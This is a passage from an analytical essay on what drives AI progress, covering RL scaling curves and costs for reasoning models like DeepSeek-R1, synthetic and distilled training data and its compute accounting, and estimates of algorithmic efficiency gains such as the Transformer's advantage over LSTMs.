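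They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are right after C hours of RL, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited RL. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A recipe can therefore be good because it approaches its ceiling sooner or because its ceiling is higher.

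The distinction matters because the curves can cross. For example, two hypothetical recipes might both start at 30% with B = 1.5. Recipe X has a ceiling of 55% and reaches half its gain at 1,000 hours, while recipe Y has a ceiling of 65% and reaches half its gain at 3,000 hours.

| Chip-hours per run | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe X | 42.5% | 52.2% | 54.6% |
| Recipe Y | 35.6% | 51.2% | 62.4% |

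A laboratory limited to 4,000 hours per run would choose X, while one with 16,000 would choose Y. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this kind of reversal. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach. Small batches of problems gave better results at first, but larger batches later overtook them.

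This supports the selection claim, but the study also found that, with a stable recipe, the early part of the curve predicts the rest. A fit to the first 50,000 hours of the study's largest run on the 8-billion-parameter model predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the curve levelled off near 65% as the run continued to 100,000 hours. So a laboratory may be able to pick recipe Y without completing the full run if it compares curves as well as scores.

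The saving is limited because the study's extrapolations covered only a factor of two or three in compute, far less than the gap between a university's budget and OpenAI's. They also left out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs because early results were misleading, and the starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for the older H800 chip, many university groups could afford the $8,000 for a single 4,000-hour trial, but few could afford the whole study, which would cost at least $800,000.

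ScaleRL, the resulting recipe, combines only existing methods, including a modified loss (the quantity that training minimises) from the company MiniMax and a rule that drops groups whose rewards are all equal. The researchers then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the changed recipes reached nearly the same performance ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they got there. Once a recipe is good overall, a wrong choice on one component therefore mostly wastes compute.

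Work in 2026 has turned to how to allocate RL compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly fixed and varies how much of it goes to a larger model, more attempts, more updates or better feedback. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. If these power laws hold at frontier scale, developers could use small runs to set these values and would need fewer large runs.

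### What else changed between 2022 and 2024

The most obvious change was in the base models. GPT-J solved 3% of grade-school problems before it was trained with STaR. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1, solved 15.6% of much harder competition problems before any RL. Compute accounts for part of this improvement. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion parameters active for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × active parameters × tokens gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its training.

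Data accounts for another part. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pre-training text contained a lot of maths and code, and so a lot of written reasoning. It also included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose. Such pages were rare in early 2022. The base model may therefore have learned some of its reasoning from stronger models before RL began.

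The supply of problems with checkable answers is a weaker explanation. STaR used about 7,500 maths problems for training, while DeepSeek collected about 80,000 problems in maths, code, science and logic. But DeepSeek's maths problems came from competitions held before 2023. Most of them must have existed when STaR appeared, and a determined team could have collected them then.

Engineering choices had a large effect on results. R1-Zero's traces were initially limited to 32,768 tokens, and its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled that limit late in training. Generating millions of long traces takes most of the hardware. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips generated traces and the other 16 updated the model. The two groups of chips also ran different software, which gave slightly different probabilities for the same token and so distorted ρ in the formula above. MiniMax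 had found that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch. When Khatri and colleagues added the fix to an early version of their recipe, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%.

This fits the engineering account. But the fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, so other good choices could partly replace it.

Running GRPO on GPT-J with modern software and DeepSeek's problems would best separate these causes, but none of these studies did that. The closest evidence, GPT-2's failure and DeepSeek's failed early runs, suggests that the base model was the cause. If so, the waiting claim holds in a modified form. The method could not work until models were right often enough to learn from their own correct answers, and developers got those models through better data as well as more compute.

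### What R1 cost

DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000. This covers 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 to create fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself, all at $2 an hour. The total is tiny for a frontier developer and, taken alone, suggests that compute was hardly an obstacle.

But the figure leaves out the base model and most of the experiments. Khatri and colleagues calculate that the RL for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, so the base model took about 2.7 million chip-hours, or $5.3 million at the same price. DeepSeek had also tried the smaller models that failed, the step rewards and the tree search, and it had tested the method on a model with about 30 billion parameters before it felt confident enough to scale up. DeepSeek does not report what any of this work cost.

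The training would therefore cost roughly $294,000 for someone who already had the base model and knew the method. DeepSeek released R1's parameters and described the method, so many others were soon close to that position. Compute was a much smaller obstacle for them than for the first developers, which may be why reasoning models spread so quickly. Discovering the method cost more, but nobody outside OpenAI and DeepSeek knows how much more.

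### Whether RL adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that RL only brings out what a base model can already do. If so, the gains from RL will run out unless pre-training keeps improving. The paper found that the reasoning in RL-trained models' traces was already within the range of what their base models produce, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six popular RL algorithms performed about equally well, and all fell far short of the base model's potential. Distillation, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

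RL can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and RL raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to zero. The average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model would solve only A.

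One reply is that the RL runs in such studies are too short, which would make compute the missing input. ProRL trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, this training produced solution strategies that the base model did not have. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) instead points to the choice and order of the data. It argues that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

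The dispute is partly about what counts as adding an ability. A trace that a base model would write once in a million attempts is within its range in principle, but users would almost never see it. If RL makes such a trace common, it has in practice added an ability. By the arithmetic above, though, RL would hardly ever find that trace directly, so it would have to work in stages, first making easier successes more common.

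In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, every recipe leveled off for a given model and set of problems, and a larger model passed the smaller one's best score with a sixth of the RL compute. Both results suggest that the base model matters a great deal. But changes to the loss and numerical precision also moved the ceiling with the same base model, so the base model does not set the limit on its own.

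### The size of the gain, and GPT-5

Epoch AI estimated how much extra pre-training compute would have improved scores as much as the new method did. It fitted a curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Dividing that by the compute GPT-4o actually used gives the compute-equivalent gain, which was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built from.

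Some of that gain comes from longer thinking rather than better training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times more text when it used extended thinking. Epoch AI's rough calculation for this model attributes the gain about equally to training and longer thinking, so each would contribute around threefold if the total is tenfold. The compute that developers saved on training was therefore partly offset by the extra compute needed each time someone used the model. The gain also varied by task, with large improvements in maths and programming but essentially none on about a tenth of the benchmarks.

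A tenfold gain for a fifth more training compute suggests that ideas matter, but RL on reasoning traces also depends on scale, at least over the range of models compared here. The estimate is for models about as strong as GPT-4o. On the models that failed in DeepSeek's early tests, the gain would have been close to 1, meaning almost no improvement. The estimate also counts only the final training runs and leaves out whatever OpenAI spent on getting the method to work.

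Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how the new method changed OpenAI's choices. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although each earlier version of GPT had used more than the one before. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

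OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better result. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, which need more compute on a larger model because each trace takes more compute to generate. OpenAI may also have lacked enough good post-training data, and it faced competitive pressure to release a model soon. Its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

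If this is right, OpenAI was limited more by compute for experiments than by compute for the final run, as one would expect from the budget claim for a very rich company. But this account is an outsider's reconstruction, and a shortage of data or a deadline could have led to the same decision.

Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It added that a shortage of good pre-training text, or of tasks suitable for RL, might slow this growth, in which case more chips alone would not solve the problem.

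## Synthetic data for fine-tuning

DeepSeek's distilled models learned to reason by training on text that another model had written. Developers have fine-tuned models on such synthetic data since at least 2022, and some now add trillions of tokens of it to their pre-training data. This makes it harder to separate data from compute as explanations of AI progress, because a developer with a good model can use compute to generate training data.

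### From Self-Instruct to phi

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own fine-tuning data. They started with a pool of 175 tasks written by hand. In each round they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and had it write more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. A program discarded instructions too similar to existing ones and added the rest to the pool, which grew to about 52,000 instructions. Fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had learned from human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8.

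One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and found that only 54% were valid in every respect. The data could still help because the original GPT-3 usually responded with irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop. Much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like.

Three months later, Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) applied the idea with a stronger generator. The researchers generated 52,000 examples with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500, or about one cent each, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on them.

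This history gives the waiting claim little support. GPT-3 was more than two years old when *Self-Instruct* appeared, and generating the examples took little compute, so a shortage of compute can hardly explain the gap between the two. Scale may have mattered before GPT-3. Wang and colleagues suspected that their method works best with large models, but left this for others to test.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft then tried to teach a model a whole subject, programming, with synthetic data. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, they trained phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on filtered web code and on textbooks that GPT-3.5 wrote. To filter the code, they had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 samples, then trained a small classifier to predict its ratings for the other 35 million. They varied the textbooks' topics and intended audiences to reduce repetition.

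The researchers also trained a smaller version with 350 million parameters. After training on about 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code, it solved 12.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. When trained on filtered code instead, it solved 17.7% after fewer than half as many steps, and adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1%. The full-sized model improved from 29% to 51% when the researchers fine-tuned it on exercises generated by GPT-3.5, which itself scored 47%. The exercises have the same form as the test problems, which probably explains part of the improvement.

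By 2024 the phi researchers were using 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, totalling about 400 billion tokens. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) compared the resulting 14-billion-parameter model with its teacher, GPT-4o. Phi-4 scored 56.1% to GPT-4o's 50.6% on graduate-level science questions, and 80.4% to 74.6% on competition maths. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0% to GPT-4o's 39.4%. A student model can apparently surpass its teacher on problems for which developers can filter the answers, but the synthetic data did not give this small model its teacher's factual knowledge.

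### How developers make the data

A developer can also use human-written text as the answers and generate only the instructions. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an instruction that each web document could answer, and then had the model select the best pairs. Newer pipelines choose tasks to fit a model's weaknesses. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) ran its model on a few programming tasks, sorted the failures into types, and searched for code repositories that would provide practice on them.

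When a program can check the result, developers keep only the successful attempts, as in STaR. The Nanbeige developers kept an agent's attempt at a programming task only if the changed code passed both the tests for the task and tests checking that the change broke nothing else. When nobody knows the right answer, developers can treat the most common of several generated answers as correct, as Abdin and colleagues did. They dropped questions on which every answer agreed, as too easy, and those on which the answers were entirely inconsistent, as too hard or ambiguous.

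A successful attempt may still be a poor training example. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a filter that also rejected attempts in which the agent used banned version-control commands or kept editing and testing without making progress.

A developer can also have a model rewrite existing text as questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used five prompts of this kind to rewrite web pages of fairly good quality, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. The generator was Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a looser method, in which the generator writes a textbook chapter from random web keywords alone, with no source text to supply the facts.

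Distillation can combine several teachers. For Ultra, NVIDIA used models from several companies, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which produced about 370,000 conversations in which an agent operates a computer through typed commands. NVIDIA also trained more than ten specialised teachers of its own. Ultra then wrote its own answers, and the teachers guided it on each token.

### What an accepted example costs

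If a program keeps only verified answers, the price depends on how often the generator succeeds:

Cost per accepted example = price of a sample ÷ acceptance rate

At one cent a sample, an accepted example costs $1 from a weak generator with a 1% acceptance rate, but 2 cents if the rate is 50%. A stronger generator can therefore be cheaper even at a much higher price per sample. At ten cents a sample and a 50% acceptance rate, an accepted example costs 20 cents, a fifth of what it costs with the weak generator.

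A weak generator also produces worse data when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and one in 100 wrong ones.

| Share of samples that are right | Cost of each right example | Share of accepted examples that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 | 50% |
| 10% | $0.10 | 8% |
| 50% | $0.02 | 1% |

In the first row, 10,000 samples include 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones, and the checker accepts 99 of the wrong ones. Generating more samples would enlarge the dataset without lowering its share of wrong answers. To lower that share, the developer needs a better checker or a better generator, and a better generator takes compute to train.

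Developers also have to pay for the tasks. In a small study for *Orchard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 192 tasks for AI agents at an average cost of $4.90 each. Another model, MiniMax-M2.5, attempted each task five times, and the researchers kept the 561 attempts that succeeded. The tasks alone cost about $1.68 per successful attempt.

### Counting the teacher's compute

Distillation can make a model appear to have needed far less compute than it did. DistilBERT, an early example, retained 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI. But DistilBERT needed BERT as its teacher, and training both took 103% of the compute for BERT alone. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would give a misleading efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold.

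A fuller account would be

Cost per student = S + (T + G) ÷ n

S is the compute used to train the student, T the compute used to train the teacher, G the compute used to generate the data, and n the number of students that share the data. Suppose T is 1,000 units and S and G are 10 each. The total is then 1,020 units for a single student, but about 20 per student if 100 students share the data. A company that has already trained the teacher for its customers can reasonably ignore T when deciding whether to make a student, but not when explaining where the student's ability came from.

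Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the energy for everything except T. They fine-tuned student models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on either the original answers in several datasets or new answers from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Generating the new answers took 10.6 kilowatt-hours, and training the smallest student on them took 5.35. For that student, using the new answers took 2.4 times as much energy in total as fine-tuning on the original ones, with almost no gain in quality.

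Students finished training sooner on the synthetic answers, so the method saves energy if enough students share one dataset. The break-even number is G divided by the energy saved per student. For the smallest model this is 10.6 ÷ (6.30 − 5.35), or about 11 students, and for the largest it is two or three. But the two larger students were clearly worse when trained on the synthetic answers. The study also left out the teacher's compute for the ordinary fine-tuning, whose maths dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

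The compute behind a released dataset can come from several companies' budgets. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a fine-tuning set built mainly from data released by NVIDIA. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), NVIDIA generated one of its released sets with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. A developer that downloads such a set benefits from the compute that Alibaba and DeepSeek used to train the models and NVIDIA used to generate the data, but the developer's own compute accounting includes none of it.

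The same problem affects estimates of how quickly AI is becoming more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, discusses an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. It proposes that the main explanation is distillation, in which small models improve because the large models they learn from improve. If that is right, the fall in cost partly depends on someone continuing to pay for larger models.

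### Amount, generator and filter

More synthetic data does not always help much. In *Self-Instruct*, human ratings of the model's answers almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. When the researchers kept the instructions but had a stronger model rewrite the answers, the result improved by 10%. Lambert and Luccioni cut their set of prompts from about 7,000 to 3,500 and got student models of comparable quality.

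Larger sets have done better for reasoning. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on data for fine-tuning reasoning models, most of which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples. Sampling up to 16 answers to each question increased the amount of data and significantly improved results. The final set of 1.2 million examples also beat s1.1 and LIMO, two hand-selected sets of about 1,000 hard problems. Perhaps a small set is enough to teach a format or bring out an ability the model already has, while harder skills need more examples.

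The variety of the data also matters. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) found that coding agents kept improving with more tokens of specialised training, but that an agent trained with one scaffold (the software through which a model uses its tools) did much worse with others.

The strongest model is not always the best generator. Guha and colleagues found QwQ-32B a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scores higher on the tests they were targeting. For rewriting web text, a very small generator can be enough. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used generators with between 135 million and 27 billion parameters and trained new models on their output. The table gives the new models' average benchmark scores when the generator turned web pages into maths problems.

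| Size of the new model | 270M generator | 1B generator | 12B generator | 27B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.31 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 6.2 billion parameters | 14.39 | 16.85 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The generator's size made a large difference below a billion parameters but almost none above that, probably because the source page already contains the facts and the generator only has to rearrange them. One complicated prompt, which asks the generator to plan before it rewrites, did work better with a 4-billion-parameter generator.

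The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of generator. All four new prompts did better than the best unmodified web text, which scored 13.77, but most of the older prompts did not. The researchers then used a generator with 1.7 billion parameters to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100-hours. An earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model, had taken about 352,000 H100-hours. At $2 an hour, the new dataset cost about $29,000 and the earlier one about $700,000. Knowing what to generate saved a lot of compute, but the experiments needed to find that out generated over a trillion tokens, about twice as many as the finished dataset contains.

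Findings conflict on whether filtering helps. It helped phi-1 a lot, but Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers and found that none significantly improved results. This may be because the phi researchers filtered raw web code, much of it useless for learning, while Guha and colleagues filtered answers from a strong teacher model. As the table of accepted examples shows, a checker has little to remove when most answers are already right.

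Choosing better questions did help Guha and colleagues. Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing 16, and selecting the harder questions also improved results. *Autodata* (2026) compared two successors of Self-Instruct using about 1,300 examples from each. On the easier of two tests, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.630 before training, 0.727 after training on data from the simpler method, and 0.774 after training on data from the other method, in which an AI agent worked to improve the examples. Since both methods supplied the same number of examples, the difference between them came from the quality of the examples.

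### Repeated training on model output

Models tend to produce common kinds of text and leave out rare ones. If one document in 1,000 is of some unusual kind, even a model that reproduces this proportion exactly has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of writing 1,000 documents without including one. A new model trained only on those documents would never see that kind, and neither would any model trained on its output. Researchers call this cumulative loss model collapse. In 2023, Gunasekar and colleagues mentioned that researchers were already debating the danger.

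Niklaus and colleagues studied a single round and found that, for all four of their new prompts, models trained only on rewritten text did worse than models trained on an equal mix of rewritten and original text. The difference was only 0.1 points for maths problems but 2.0 for tutorials. Adding original text mainly improved scores on tests of common sense and everyday language. In a separate test, mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text beat the best web text alone, and those with 60% to 80% did best.

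They also found that tidy output can make poor training data. When Qwen 3 turned pages into maths problems, every sample had the required problem and solution, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2, a model of similar size, had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's output performed better. In 1,000 samples, 115 of Qwen 3's began with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

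The usual reply to worries about model collapse is that developers, contrary to what the theory assumes, keep human text in the mix, base much of the synthetic text on human sources and discard bad output. Companies have in effect already gone through more than one round of training on synthetic data, since Qwen3, which generated much of NVIDIA's synthetic data, was itself trained on synthetic text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* still reports that NVIDIA's model scores higher than four other open base models on most tests.

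That is evidence against a rapid general decline, but less clearly against a loss of variety. Ultra came last of the five models on WinoGrande and PIQA, two of the common-sense tests on which Niklaus and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic text do badly. The five models differ in many other ways, so this may be a coincidence.

Mistakes can also get past the filters. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in source texts could severely damage the synthetic documents made from them. NVIDIA had already begun training *Nemotron 3 Nano* when it discovered that its quality filter was giving high scores to some translated advertisements and small talk.

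### Whether most progress is progress in data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the progress that growth in compute cannot explain, which analysts often credit to better algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, which is far better than Meta's older Llama 2 even though he considers their designs and training methods practically identical. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's also included huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and benchmark-style multiple-choice questions. Millidge admits that he gives no detailed evidence, and two models from different companies are not a controlled comparison.

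*Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a larger gain from data than from model design, but this only partly supports his argument. It compared different selections of mostly the same web text and did not investigate synthetic or expert-written data, which much of his argument depends on.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks down the fall in the cost of training one small model. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while Karpathy's nanochat does it for $73, a 600-fold reduction. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and better data 8. On these guesses, data is the largest factor but accounts for less than half of the improvement in software.

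There is also evidence against giving data most of the credit for progress. Epoch AI points out that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. How much credit data deserves also depends on how progress is measured. Training on questions like those in a benchmark raises benchmark scores but may do little for a model's ability to predict ordinary text, which other studies measure. Alex Fogelson, who co-wrote one of those studies, says it does not claim that data explains the progress that its list of algorithms leaves unexplained.

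Even if Millidge is right about the size of the effect, developers may need compute to get good data. NVIDIA tested a set of legal texts by adding them to the last 100 billion tokens of training for a partly trained Nemotron 3 Nano. The model's average score on legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. With 3 billion parameters active for each token, the test took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly $4,000 of chip time at 25% utilisation. That is cheap, but the test relied on a model that had already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens, which took about 150 times as much compute.

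Guha and colleagues write that this kind of search is "prohibitively expensive for many researchers", because of the cost of running teachers and training models. If each of their 1,000 experiments used the standard 31,600 examples, they trained on about 32 million examples in total to design a set of 1.2 million. Still, the experiments didn't need to be frontier-sized. A group made up mainly of universities ran them with small models and a teacher that DeepSeek had released.

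Making a good dataset also takes judgement. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the report on phi-1.5, concludes that it "demands more than raw computational power". The researchers chose 20,000 topics to start from, and they stress the need to revise repeatedly and to understand the gaps in the model's knowledge.

Developers also buy data from people. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including RL environments. These are simulated settings, such as a replica shopping website, in which a model practises tasks. Millidge thinks developers spend far less on data than on compute, but that spending on data may be growing as fast.

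Experts mostly provide realistic, difficult tasks and reliable ways to check the results, which models are still bad at producing. For Ultra, NVIDIA worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, then had MiniMax and GLM models generate the solutions. *Micius-Flash* (2026) turned real, expert-reviewed work scenarios from the semiconductor industry into environments that generate many tasks.

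Human work and compute are therefore complements here, and the balance shifts toward human work as generators improve. Suppose an expert charges $100 for a problem, and the developer wants 100 verified solutions to it at one cent a sample. With a 1% acceptance rate, the solutions cost another $100. At 50% they cost $2, and nearly all of the money goes to the expert. Better models could turn a shortage of compute into a shortage of good problems, unless they also learn to write the problems. The $4.90 tasks in *Orchard* are a first step, but their starting material came from an existing benchmark and popular agent workflows.

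## The Transformer and the gains that grow with scale

Until 2017, the standard design for a language model was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, so a computer has to finish each step before it can start the next. The Transformer instead uses attention, a calculation that compares each token with the others. It can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes efficient use of a large group of chips. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons.

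In very small models, switching from an LSTM to a Transformer cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about six. In large models, the factor may be in the thousands. If so, much of a decade's apparently steady algorithmic progress came from the Transformer, which became more valuable as developers bought more chips.

### How analysts measure algorithmic progress

Analysts usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. If reaching a score took 10^24 FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10^23 this year, progress was fourfold. Most estimates include better data as well as better algorithms, since both reduce the compute needed.

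Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates, which mostly cover pre-training. Two are by Anson Ho and colleagues, and the others are by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill and colleagues.

| Estimate | Progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |
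| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |

The disagreement is larger than it looks because the rates compound. Over five years, progress of 3× a year makes training 243 times more efficient, while 20× a year makes it 3.2 million times more efficient.

One way to get such an estimate is to choose a level of performance, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Often only a handful of models are suitable, so one unusual pair can dominate the estimate. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that pair implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

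The alternative is a statistical model that relates compute, release date and performance across many AI models. Ho and colleagues assumed in their 2024 estimate that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But developers with more compute tend to have better methods too, and the two advantages are hard to separate statistically. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

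Both approaches also need compute figures, which companies often keep secret, and tests that stay useful for many years, which are rare. Hardly any public data exists on post-training compute. The Epoch AI article's best guess for all of training is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

Progress of 10× a year would make models a million times more efficient in six years, but GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not look very different as algorithms. Progress has also been much slower in experiments on small models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured 1.57× a year when it changed the data and the model recipe together, or about 15-fold from 2019 to 2025. The gains it measured separately for data and for models would multiply to 44-fold, so they evidently overlap. The paper suggests that its runs were too small for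 many of the gains to appear.

### Small gains in small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions account for the measured progress. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. By the 6 × N × D rule, each run took only about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP, less than two seconds on an H100 at full speed.

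| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.87× |
| Rescaling the numbers before each attention step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Encoding with sine waves | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Recent schedules for the size of each adjustment | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

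Even these figures overstate the total gain when multiplied together. When the researchers reversed four post-2017 changes at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, rather than the 3.43 that multiplication predicted. The whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 6.28, rather than the predicted 16.66. A plausible reason is that the parts of a modern model are suited to each other, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in an old one.

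Gundlach and colleagues used published results for changes that they could not easily test. The most important of these is the mixture of experts, a design that divides part of a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. They estimated its gain at 2× or less. They also found that papers proposing a method report larger gains from it than later papers that use it only for comparison. All the known changes together gave a gain of less than 100× when measured in small models, so at least a factor of 220 was unaccounted for.

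### A gain that grows with compute

To look for the missing factor, the researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also built a "retro" Transformer with several parts from 2017. For each design they fitted the best loss, L, that it reached with compute C:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the starting level and α sets how fast the avoidable loss falls.

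| Design | A | α | Fall in avoidable loss from 10 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the inventions that separate them give a roughly constant gain. The LSTM improves more slowly, and falls further behind with every increase in compute. Epoch AI gives the Transformer's advantage as 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, the power is

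ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln(30) = 0.42

Continuing at that rate to 10^23 FLOP gives

26 × (10^23 ÷ (3 × 10^16))^0.42 ≈ 14,000

Epoch AI estimates the extrapolated gain at over 20,000×, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 21,400× at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The 21,400× figure includes a twofold gain from mixture of experts, so it is compatible with the simple calculation.

They split the 21,400× gain into factors of 846 for the step from LSTMs to Transformers, almost 10 for a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, and about 2.5 for everything else. The first two account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for factors that multiply. For the period up to 2023, all these changes together account for 6,930× of the 22,000×, and the first two for 2,700×. The factor of about 3 between 6,930 and 22,000 could come from better data, better ways of splitting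 text into tokens, or many small inventions.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

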